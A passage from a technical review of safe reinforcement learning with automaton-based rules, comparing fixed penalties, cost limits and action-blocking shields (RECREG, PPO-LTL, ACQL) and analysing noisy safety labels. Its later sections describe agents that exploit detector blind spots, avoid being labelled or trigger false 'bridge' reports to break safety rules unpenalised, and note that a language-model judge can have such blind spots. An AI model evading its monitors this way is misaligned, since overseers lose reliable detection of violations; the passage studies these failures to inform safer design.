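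Quint and colleagues see a slight benefit from blocking during training as well as in the test. Scores are higher with blocking throughout in five of the eight rows and lower in three, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the danger-zone row, an agent that commits no violations should score the same with and without blocking, yet the scores are 614 and 734. The researchers chose the settings separately for each column, so the two scores may come from agents trained differently.

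When each method used its highest-scoring settings, in six of the eight cases penalised agents outscored agents that had blocking throughout, though the penalised agents still broke the rule in most of those six. For dithering in Seaquest, blocking gave a higher score (2,285 compared with 1,998) and fewer violations (none, compared with 1.58 per 100 steps).

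## Penalties compared with cost limits and action blocking

A designer can use a safety automaton to penalise violations by a fixed amount, to count them as a separate cost with its own limit, or to block risky actions before the agent takes them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) divides the field in the same way and favours blocking, because an agent trained with penalties may still choose an unsafe action.

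### The same rule enforced three ways

In the stay-or-cross example, staying put earns nothing, while a successful crossing earns 10, but one crossing in ten fails. If a failed crossing earns nothing, crossing has an expected task return of 9.

With a fixed penalty, the designer picks how much reward, K, the agent loses when it breaks the rule. As before, K must exceed 90 to stop the agent from crossing. The designer has to know or guess this threshold, and the agent can learn from the penalty only after breaking the rule.

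With a cost limit, the designer decides how often the agent may break the rule, and the program searches for the penalty. Each violation has a cost of 1, and the agent maximises its task return minus λ times the cost. After each round of training, the program adjusts the weight λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)),

where C is the average cost per run in that round, d is the limit and α is the step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below it.

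Suppose d = 0, α = 100 and λ starts at 0. The agent crosses at first, so each round adds 100 × 0.1 = 10 to λ. After ten rounds λ is 100, crossing is worth 9 − 10 = −1, and the agent stays put from then on. With 100 runs per round, it has broken the rule about 100 times by then.

With d = 0.05, the weight never settles. The agent crosses when the weight is below 90, which makes the weight rise, and stays when it is above 90, which makes it fall. Over many rounds, the agent crosses about half the time, which meets the limit on average but gives no protection when it crosses.

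Blocking needs no penalty or weight. The program calculates the probability that crossing leads to a violation and prevents the move if it exceeds the permitted level. If the program is given this probability in advance, the agent never has to violate a rule. Otherwise, the program has to estimate it from experience, which includes violations.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Protection during training |
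|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | The size of the penalty | None until the agent has learned from violations |
| Cost limit | The acceptable average cost | None until the weight is high enough and the agent has adapted |
| Action blocking | The acceptable risk, and a model of the environment or a way to learn the risk | From the first step if the model is correct, otherwise only as the estimates improve |

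When the agent must never break the rule, the program can work out in advance which actions to block. It first marks the violating states of the product MDP. It then marks every state where all available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more such states. In the icy-slope example, this marks the whole slope. The program then allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

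According to Könighofer and colleagues, the model needs only the features that affect safety. For example, a shield for a delivery drone can ignore the drone's destination. Current methods can handle models with billions of states.

The program can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement is easier to add to an existing algorithm, but the program must credit the reward to the replacement action, or the agent will learn to value the forbidden one.

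### A cost limit for driving rules

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the cost-limit method to rules about collisions, leaving the road and crossing lane markings. The method, PPO-LTL, runs an automaton for each rule and issues a cost when an automaton makes a transition that counts as a violation. More serious rules have higher costs. A goal such as reaching the destination keeps generating a cost until the agent achieves it.

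The program adjusts the weights by the rule above. PPO improves a policy by estimating how much better each action is than the average action in the same state. PPO-LTL makes this estimate separately for the reward and the costs, then subtracts the weighted cost estimates from the reward estimate, so the agent still learns from one combined number.

The main test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with three training runs of 100,000 steps for each method. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

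| Agent | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety signal | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO with action blocking | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| Collision cost only, loose limit | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 |

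PPO-LTL had the lowest collision rate, but the difference could be due to chance, given three runs and such large variation. The variant without temporal rules (last row) did about as well as PPO-LTL with the looser limit. The experiment therefore does not show that the automata helped.

The weights are also surprisingly small. With the limit of 0.02, the agent ended with an average cost of 0.25, and λ had reached only 0.03. If the cost and the limit use the same units, the agent's average cost was more than twelve times the limit, and the weight had risen too slowly to prevent this. With the limit of 0.1, λ ended at 0.00, so the costs hardly affected the final policy. The convergence theorem doesn't rule out such results, because its error bound includes terms that don't shrink with more training.

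In Zones, where a robot moves between coloured areas, plain PPO hit walls in 3.7% of cases and the two PPO-LTL agents in 4.3% and 4.7%, with similar rewards. Zhang and colleagues argue that PPO-LTL's advantage is that it obeys the temporal rules. But they report the cost of breaking those rules only for PPO-Lagrangian, so readers cannot compare the methods on this. The automata added only about 4% to training time in Zones and under 1% in CARLA.

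### A learned cost that rules out actions

Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL) uses the cost to filter actions instead of subtracting it from the reward. For each automaton state, Manganaris and colleagues list the transitions that lead to a violating state, and the safety condition is that none of these transitions happens.

The program measures how far the agent is from breaking the current condition, as a margin c that is positive when the agent is safe and negative when it is not. A network then learns the lowest margin that the agent will reach from now on. Its training target is

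γ_c × min(c, next estimate) + (1 − γ_c) × c.

Suppose the margin is 0.3 now, but the agent is heading for a violation with a margin of −0.1. With γ_c = 0.5, the target is −0.05 + 0.15 = 0.1, so the action looks safe. With γ_c = 0.9, it is −0.09 + 0.03 = −0.06, which correctly marks the action as unsafe. The program therefore raises γ_c towards 1 during training. (The update printed in the convergence proof would settle at 0.5, evidently by mistake, since the rest of the proof needs it to reach 1.)

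The agent chooses the most rewarding action whose estimated lowest margin is above zero. Because the estimate is an average, this threshold suits a deterministic world better than a random one. For example, if a crossing has a 90% chance of succeeding with a lowest margin of 0.5 and a 10% chance of failing with a lowest margin of −0.5, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent may cross despite the risk.

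Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with two methods that treat violations differently. The Logical Options Framework trains a separate policy for each subgoal and gives a penalty of −1,000 for every unsafe step. The other method, a reward machine, ends the run when a rule is violated. The table shows success rates in per cent for a simulated point robot, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant", averaged over five training runs.

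| Task | ACQL | Penalty of −1,000 | Run ends at violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order, no hazard | 83.8 / 100 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 98.8 / 91.2 | 0 / 0 / 1.2 |
| One goal, one forbidden region | 100 / 95 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 8.8 | 3.8 / 2.5 / 3.8 |
| Region forbidden until the first goal | 60 / 97.5 / 87.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 / 0 |
| Endless loop with a forbidden region | 62.5 / 82.5 / 77.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

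The reward machine failed even without a hazard, so its other failures are weak evidence about safety. The Logical Options Framework provides better evidence, because it did well with two goals but failed once there was a region to avoid. Its handling of safety probably caused that failure, although a smaller penalty might have worked better.

ACQL's advantage also comes partly from hindsight replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did reach. Without it, ACQL's average success rate fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

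Another test kept the cost separate but had the network predict the total of future costs instead of the lowest margin. On the tasks with hazards, success fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits. Separating safety from the task is therefore not enough if the agent cannot learn the safety signal accurately.

### How RECREG decides what to block

ACQL tests each action on its own, so small risks can add up. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step, action B has a 10% risk of a violation and action A has none, and the designer permits a 10% risk in total. A shield that checks each step separately can allow B every time, because the agent could still switch to A for the rest of the run. An agent that takes B four times breaks the rule with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

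RECREG deals with this by giving each step t its own risk allowance, ε_t, so that the allowances add up to no more than a total ε. Goodall and Belardinelli train two policies at once. The task policy maximises the task reward. The backup policy minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule, using eventual discounting. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The program estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and follows the backup policy from then on.
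3. If the estimate is within ε_t, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action.
4. Both policies learn from the result, and the task policy also learns a value of 0 for any action that the program rejected.

The last step is meant to stop the task policy from endlessly proposing the same unsafe actions, which can happen when a program silently replaces them. It works only if rewards are never negative, which the convergence theorem assumes. On the bridge grid, where most moves earn −1, a rejected action with a value of 0 could have a higher value than every safe one. The same problem could arise in Media Streaming, one of RECREG's own test environments, where every reward is 0 or −1.

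The second step is the main difference from Recovery RL, an earlier method with a task policy and a recovery policy. Recovery RL estimates an action's risk from the agent's current overall behaviour, so an unsafe task policy can make harmless actions look dangerous. For example, moving to a square beside lava can look dangerous because of what the task policy might do next, but the move is safe enough if the backup policy would then move away from the lava.

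According to Theorem 1 in the RECREG paper, the agent's safety probability is at least 1 − ε if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε and the step allowances add up to at most ε. This is not quite right, because the agent can incur both the backup policy's risk and the risk allowed at each step. Suppose ε is 5% and each of two steps has an allowance of 2.5%. At the first step, every action has a 4.9% risk, so the program rejects the task policy's proposal and the backup policy acts. At the second step, the backup policy would choose an action with no risk, but the task policy proposes one with a 2.4% risk, which the program allows. The total risk is 1 − 0.951 × 0.976, or about 7.2%.

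The correct bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances, since each action by the task policy adds at most ε_t. The total can therefore approach 2ε. The error matters little if the backup policy is almost perfectly safe at the start.

RECREG has three modes that estimate risk in different ways. All three use the known automaton. The speeds are for MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man with 8,124 states.

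| Mode | How the program estimates risk | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Calculates it from known transition probabilities | about 2,600 |
| Model-based | Estimates the probabilities from past moves, then calculates the risk or simulates 10,000 futures | about 250, or 27 with simulation |
| Model-free | Learns the risk directly | about 2,600 |

In the model-free mode, the program keeps a separate estimate of the probability of a violation for each number of steps remaining. The target for a five-step estimate is 1 if the next state is violating. Otherwise, it is the four-step estimate for the next state and the action the backup policy takes there. Averaging these targets over many moves gives the probability of a violation within five steps.

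Only the exact mode can protect the agent from the first step onward. In the other two modes, the program may allow dangerous actions while its estimates are still poor.

### Results in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two learning modes with other methods in nine settings. In Media Streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty without refilling it too fast. The bridge and colour environments are slippery grids with dangerous squares. In MiniPacman, the agent collects food and avoids a ghost.

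Each cell gives the return, with the safety probability in brackets, averaged over the last 100 episodes of ten training runs. The fixed-penalty agent uses Q-learning, with a penalty weight of 100 in Media Streaming and 10 elsewhere.

| Setting and safety target | Fixed penalty | TRPO-Lagrangian (cost limit) | RECREG, model-free | RECREG, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming, 0.96 | −22.3 (0.975) | −24.1 (0.986) | −21.7 (0.961) | −22.9 (0.985) |
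| Bridge Crossing, 0.95 | 0.998 (0.998) | 0.000 (0.939) | 0.998 (0.998) | 0.997 (0.998) |
| Bridge Crossing V2, 0.99 | 0.414 (0.985) | 0.495 (0.994) | 0.665 (0.995) | 0.681 (0.985) |
| ColourWorld, 0.95 | 1.000 (0.998) | 1.000 (0.974) | 0.911 (0.996) | 0.706 (0.980) |
| Colour Bomb, rule 2, 0.95 | 0.996 (0.996) | 1.000 (0.961) | 0.935 (0.996) | 0.885 (0.993) |
| Colour Bomb V2, rule 1, 0.99 | 20.5 (0.877) | 21.3 (0.975) | 21.4 (0.980) | 18.5 (0.986) |
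| Colour Bomb V2, rule 2, 0.99 | 22.7 (0.949) | 23.3 (0.853) | 22.0 (0.978) | 24.9 (0.967) |
| Colour Bomb V2, rule 3, 0.99 | 22.4 (0.947) | 21.3 (0.979) | 26.5 (0.979) | 23.2 (0.996) |
| MiniPacman, 0.99 | 0.925 (0.883) | 0.981 (0.894) | 0.912 (0.894) | 0.063 (0.984) |

Goodall and Belardinelli write that RECREG met the target in almost all cases. By the targets in the table, each of RECREG's modes succeeded in five of the nine settings, and TRPO-Lagrangian and the fixed penalty each succeeded in four. However, the paper's description of the environments gives a different target for Colour Bomb V2, 0.975. With that target, the model-free mode succeeded in eight settings, the model-based mode and TRPO-Lagrangian each in six, and the fixed penalty still in four.

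All three cost-limit methods Goodall and Belardinelli tested earned no reward in Bridge Crossing. This may be due more to exploration than to cost limits, because these methods use a different kind of learning algorithm from the Q-learning used by RECREG and the fixed penalty. Goodall and Belardinelli plot the results for Recovery RL but give no scores.

They also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, another blocking method that requires known transition probabilities. ProbShield lets the agent decide how to divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. It can therefore find the best policy for a given total risk, but the agent has many more choices to learn about.

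| Setting and safety target | RECREG, exact | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming, 0.96 | −21.4 (0.951) | −26.0 (0.990) |
| Bridge Crossing, 0.95 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.933 (0.978) |
| Colour Bomb V2, rule 3, 0.99 | 26.3 (0.997) | 19.0 (0.985) |
| MiniPacman, 0.99 | 0.995 (0.997) | 0.966 (0.993) |

RECREG had the higher return in every setting, and each method narrowly missed one target. But the comparison may favour RECREG, because ProbShield's listed settings have a single risk limit of 1%, stricter than the targets in Media Streaming and Bridge Crossing. ProbShield also learned with PPO and a neural network, while RECREG used tables.

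### Results in Seaquest

For video games, RECREG uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains on simulated futures. Before each move, the program simulates 512 futures, each 30 or 50 steps long, and overrides the task policy if the estimated risk is above 1%. A fixed limit of 1% per step gives no guarantee for a whole game, which can last 27,000 steps.

The Seaquest comparison included plain DreamerV3, DreamerV3 with a cost limit, and approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), an earlier blocking method. The agents trained under either the five-state rule about surfacing, oxygen and enemies or the 31-state diver rule. Each cell gives the return, with violations per 10,000 steps in brackets, averaged over five runs.

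| Method | Five-state rule | 31-state rule |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2,440 (5.30) | 2,440 (17.9) |
| DreamerV3 with a cost limit | 706 (9.83) | 580 (1.86) |
| AMBS | 2,350 (4.20) | 2,480 (2.00) |
| RECREG | 3,140 (4.43) | 2,700 (2.52) |

Blocking reduced deadline violations by a factor of seven to nine without lowering the return. It made less difference to the five-state rule, because following that rule is mostly good play anyway. RECREG's lead over AMBS is uncertain, especially under the deadline, where the standard errors are 364 and 483 points.

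In Safety Gym, blocking more clearly reduced reward. With the Car robot, RECREG earned 7.6 with a violation rate of 0.0037, while the cost-limit agent earned 11.2 with a rate of 0.0444.

### One signal or two

Omi and colleagues put safety into the reward, as do Nangue Tasse and colleagues. A single reward works with almost any learning algorithm and needs no second policy or risk estimates. Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from the RECREG experiments, where the fixed penalty tied with RECREG in Bridge Crossing, and earned more in ColourWorld and Colour Bomb while being at least as safe. A cost limit is also more like a penalty than it seems, because once the weight on the cost stops changing, the agent is maximising a reward with a fixed penalty.

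Goodall and Belardinelli argue for learning safety and the task separately. Their best evidence comes from the third rule in Colour Bomb V2. After the agent touches a bomb, this rule gives it ten steps to reach a certain kind of square and stay there. Under this rule, model-free RECREG had a higher return than the fixed penalty (26.5 compared with 22.4) and a higher safety probability (0.979 compared with 0.947).

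The penalty weight of 10 may have been too small to make safety worthwhile in Colour Bomb V2, where Q-learning without a penalty earned 32.7, about ten points more than the penalised agents. In Media Streaming, where safety also greatly reduces the agent's reward, the weight was 100 and the penalised agent met its target with a return close to RECREG's. Goodall and Belardinelli list weights of 1, 10 and 100 among their settings but report only one for each environment.

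The need for such tuning is also the strongest argument for a separate signal. If the task rewards in the stay-or-cross example doubled, the necessary penalty would rise from 90 to 180, but a 5% risk limit would still block the crossing. Designers usually find it easier to choose an acceptable risk than to decide how many task points a violation should subtract. The experiments don't show whether a well-tuned penalty would match RECREG on the harder rules. But no penalty can prevent violations that happen before the agent has learned from it, so where those would do real harm, the designer needs blocking and a reliable model.

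### When the model of the world is wrong

The guarantee from blocking depends on the accuracy of the shield's model. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield cannot prevent a danger that its model leaves out. Suppose every move succeeds in the model, but in reality one move in twenty goes in a random direction. The shield would allow the agent to walk beside the lava, although ten such moves would lead to a fall about 12% of the time.

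Action blocking can be less safe than no protection. In the Zones experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the agent with action blocking hit walls in 12% of cases, compared with 3.7% for plain PPO. They attribute this to the difficulty of blocking actions when movement is continuous.

One remedy is for the shield to treat the environment as an opponent that can choose any possible outcome, so the shield needs to know what could happen but not how likely it is. However, it may find no safe action, for instance if another aircraft could hit a drone whatever the drone does. A probabilistic shield accepts a small risk, usually over a fixed period such as the length of a mission, but it depends on accurate probabilities.

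RECREG's model-based mode learns these probabilities and keeps a margin for errors in them. In MiniPacman, this caution kept the agent fairly safe, with a safety probability of 0.984, but the agent hardly ever collected the food. In the exact mode, which uses the true probabilities, the agent had a safety probability of 0.997 and collected the food almost every time.

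## When the labels or the written rule are wrong

A safety automaton reads only labels, so a guarantee about it covers the trace of labels, not the world. For example, Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the value their monitor stores always equals the value of the formula on the trace, but they don't prove that the labels are correct. If a detector reports no lava while the agent is standing in lava, the monitor calculates the reward as if the agent were not in lava.

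Omi and colleagues write that their method leaves "no room for the unintended consequences of reward misspecification". This can be true only if the detector is accurate and the designer has written the right rule. In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues called their own assumption of perfect detectors unrealistic for many real problems, and said it was unclear what the automaton's next state should be if a detector sometimes fails.

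### What random labels assume

Omi and colleagues allow for uncertain labels, but the program draws new ones each time the agent enters a state, even one it has visited before. The definition has no separate "true" label, so a violation means a reported violation.

Drawing each label independently is a strong assumption. Suppose a detector gives a square a 30% chance of being lava. If the label is drawn afresh on each visit, an agent that steps on the square ten times gets at least one lava report with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. In reality the square either is lava or isn't, so the chance that the agent has stepped on lava is still 30% after ten visits. Lasting errors can also break the Markov property. If a smudge stays on the camera for a whole run, earlier labels help to predict later ones, but the current environment state and automaton state don't include that information.

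Even errors that are independent from step to step accumulate, because the automaton never leaves "violated". If the detector falsely reports lava on 1% of steps, an agent that avoids lava still has a 63% chance of a false violation within 100 steps. On an endless run, the automaton is certain to record a violation whatever the agent does, so every policy has a safety probability of 0 as measured by the labels.

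### Four kinds of failure

The table shows four ways an agent can touch lava without receiving the full penalty. The last two columns give the average penalty for the contact when the designer sets the full penalty at −10 or −100.

| Failure | Example | At −10 | At −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | The detector misses 5% of contacts, at random | −9.5 | −95 |
| Fixed blind spot | The detector always misses one lava square | 0 | 0 |
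| Avoiding the label | The agent points its camera away from the lava | 0 | 0 |
| Missing case in the rule | The rule permits lava although there is no bridge | 0 | 0 |

A larger penalty makes up for random misses. If the detector misses 5% of contacts with lava, raising the penalty from 10 to about 10.5 restores the intended average penalty per contact. But the agent also receives the larger penalty for false alarms, so it may start to avoid harmless squares that the detector often mislabels as lava.

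A larger penalty does not help when a random detector error can make the automaton permit a forbidden action. In the bridge grid with the workbench at the far end, suppose the detector falsely reports a workbench on one step in ten. An agent with wood can then move back and forth beside the lava until a false report puts the automaton in the "bridge" state, and then cross. This has an expected return of about −2.7, compared with about −7.30 for the safe route, and the agent never receives the penalty.

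If the detector has a fixed blind spot, the agent can learn to cross there. For example, if the detector always misses the lava at (3, 1), the four-move route through that square has a return of 4.58, whatever the size of the penalty. A test of average accuracy may not reveal the problem, because a detector that misses 5% of contacts everywhere and one that always misses one lava square in 20 both score 95% on a random sample of lava squares. Once the agent has learned to use the blind spot, the second detector misses every contact. Action blocking can have the same blind spot if the program learns to predict violations from these labels, as RECREG's learned world model does.

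Avoiding the label is harder to test for, because the agent's own behaviour causes the detector to miss the violation. The detector may work perfectly on recordings of earlier agents because none of them walked backwards onto lava with the camera facing away from it. Training with a larger penalty only increases what the agent gains by avoiding the label.

The fourth failure can happen even when every label is correct. The automaton for the bridge rule allows the agent onto any lava square once the agent has taken wood to the workbench. It does not check that the agent has built a bridge or is using the bridge to cross the lava. The designer has to change the rule, for example by adding a label for standing on the bridge.

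Automata learned from experience can leave out cases too. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe a robot that must fetch coffee and then go to an office. If the robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, the simplest automaton that fits the data includes only the office. If another route opened, the robot could go to the office without coffee, and the automaton would wrongly count the task as complete.

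### When the true automaton state is hidden

If the labels may be wrong, the program may compute a different automaton state from the one that correct labels would produce. The agent cannot observe the correct state and has to infer it from indirect evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that this is a partially observable MDP. The best action may then depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

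They compared three ways of estimating the hidden state. The simplest is to accept the most likely labels at each step and run the automaton as usual. The second keeps a probability b(q) for every automaton state and updates it by

b′(q′) = Σ b(q) × P(ℓ), where the sum runs over every q and ℓ with δ(q, ℓ) = q′.

This update treats the errors at different steps as independent. The third method estimates the automaton state from the whole history, so it can account for the same error occurring repeatedly.

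In the first test, a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but could not reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. The independent update goes wrong here in the same way as fresh draws do for the lava square. If the robot digs twice at a square with a 30% chance of gold, the estimated probability that it has gold rises to 51%.

The other tests used simulated camera images. In one, a car with only a forward-facing camera had to collect a package without running a red light. In another, a robot had to make sure three kitchen chores were done before it left the house. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot could find out only by going into the kitchen. The table gives the typical behaviour each method produced.

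| Method | Gold | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely labels | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Enters and does the chores |
| Independent updates | Digs repeatedly at the same squares | Waits for green | Wanders about outside |
| Whole history | Digs at several squares | Waits for green | Enters and does the chores |

The kitchen result follows from the update. After t steps outside, the estimated probability that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps, the estimate is about 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three, so the agent has no reason to go in. The true probability that all three are done is 1 in 27, or about 4%.

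The car that reversed through the junction could still run a red light without being labelled as breaking the rule. It could not see the light while reversing, and because the light was red less than half the time, the most likely label was "no violation". The car reversed even though Li and colleagues calculated the training rewards from the true labels. The penalty came only when the car got home, and by then the automaton state given to the car showed no violation, so it probably could not connect the penalty with the junction. If the penalty had depended on the same camera, the car would not have been penalised.

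Across eight training runs per environment, the whole-history method learned about as quickly and performed about as well as an agent with the true labels. A recurrent network without the automaton made little progress. In a fourth test, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of the right colour, all three methods worked, because the car could drive closer when it was unclear whether it had reached the pillar.

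In the three image and robot tests, the whole-history method needed examples labelled with the true automaton state, which came from 2,000 runs by a randomly acting agent. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn this way. In a real system, those rare transitions are likely to include serious violations.

Brozovich and colleagues' method also works without access to the automaton state. A network reads the history and predicts how likely the agent is to satisfy the rule, and the agent uses the network's internal features as a learned summary of its progress in place of the automaton state. Their proof assumes that every prediction is within ε of the true probability and that, in any given environment state, the true probabilities for any two automaton states differ by more than 4ε. Predictions for the same automaton state then differ by at most 2ε and predictions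 for different ones by more than 2ε, so the predictions distinguish the automaton states.

With ε = 0.05, the success probabilities must differ by more than 20 percentage points. They may not differ that much early in training. An agent that has never used the workbench may be equally likely to fail in "no wood" and in "wood", so training gives the network no signal to separate the two, although the agent will need the distinction later. The network also learns from verdicts on completed runs, so any errors in those verdicts carry over to it.

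### Rewards calculated from noisy labels

Parac and colleagues tested the harder case, in which label errors affect the reward as well as the agent's beliefs. Their program learns the automaton from noisy traces and keeps a probability for each of its states, using the independent update. At each step, the reward is

(rise in the probability of success) − (rise in the probability of failure).

Uncertain evidence brings a partial penalty. For example, if the probability that the robot has broken the rule rises from 10% to 40%, the robot loses 0.3 points.

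To turn a detector's report into a probability, the program has to consider how rare the object is. Suppose a coffee detector is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't, and 2 of the 108 squares have coffee machines. When it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

Most of the remaining doubt comes from the many squares where a false alarm is possible. Alarms for rare hazards have the same problem.

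If the robot stands still and gets the same report twice more, the independent update raises the probability that it has coffee from 65% to 88% and then 96%, even though the repeated reports add no new evidence. Parac and colleagues found that this had little practical effect in their experiments.

The experiments used three delivery and visiting tasks on random office maps, and three tasks in which the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in the right order. In the main tests, only the detectors for the first items the agent needed were noisy, and their reports were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. This is less noise than it sounds, because with two coffee machines on 108 squares, a detector whose reports are correct 80% of the time makes an error on only about one step in 213.

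Most of the results are learning curves, which the table summarises.

| Agent | Perfect labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Learns an automaton and allows for noise | Solved all six tasks | Solved all six, but less reliably on the longest office task at 80% |
| Learns an automaton and trusts every label | Solved five | Much worse, and failed the longest office task |
| Recurrent network, no automaton | Failed four and was slow on two | Much the same |

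When reports were correct 80% of the time, agents could learn to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall with four places and dropped sharply with five. If each of five necessary reports is correct 80% of the time, all five are correct in only about a third of runs, which leaves few error-free examples to learn from.

When all the relevant detectors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned automaton did better than a correct handwritten one. The handwritten automaton could go straight from its starting state to success if the detectors reported coffee and the office together. Small probabilities of this false success built up over the run, and the program ended the run once success or failure seemed at least 50% likely. The probability built up more slowly with the learned automaton. A rule that is correct for perfect labels may therefore need a different automaton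 when the labels are noisy.

Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated detectors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random runs. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The average was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.59, the lowest of all, for the decorations that the robot must not touch. Neither the learned nor the handwritten automaton led to the best performance, though the learned one was only slightly worse. Of these tests, this one is probably the closest to a fixed blind spot, because a trained classifier makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input.

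The experiment does not measure how often agents exploited such mistakes. Measuring that requires training an agent on the detector's labels and scoring it on the true ones. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. They trained a classifier on a fixed set of labelled runs, used its output to run a reward machine, and trained the agent on the resulting rewards alone, then judged the agent by the true labels. On an image-based grid and a simulated robot, their agents reliably carried out the instructions, including some that called for behaviour absent from the labelled runs.

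These were tasks to complete, and a safety rule would be a harder test. An agent that treats an unfinished task as finished fails visibly, but one that crosses lava at a blind spot gets the same reward as an agent that obeyed the rule. In the GPT-2 experiment, the judge was itself a language model, so any kind of program it consistently misread would have been such a blind spot.
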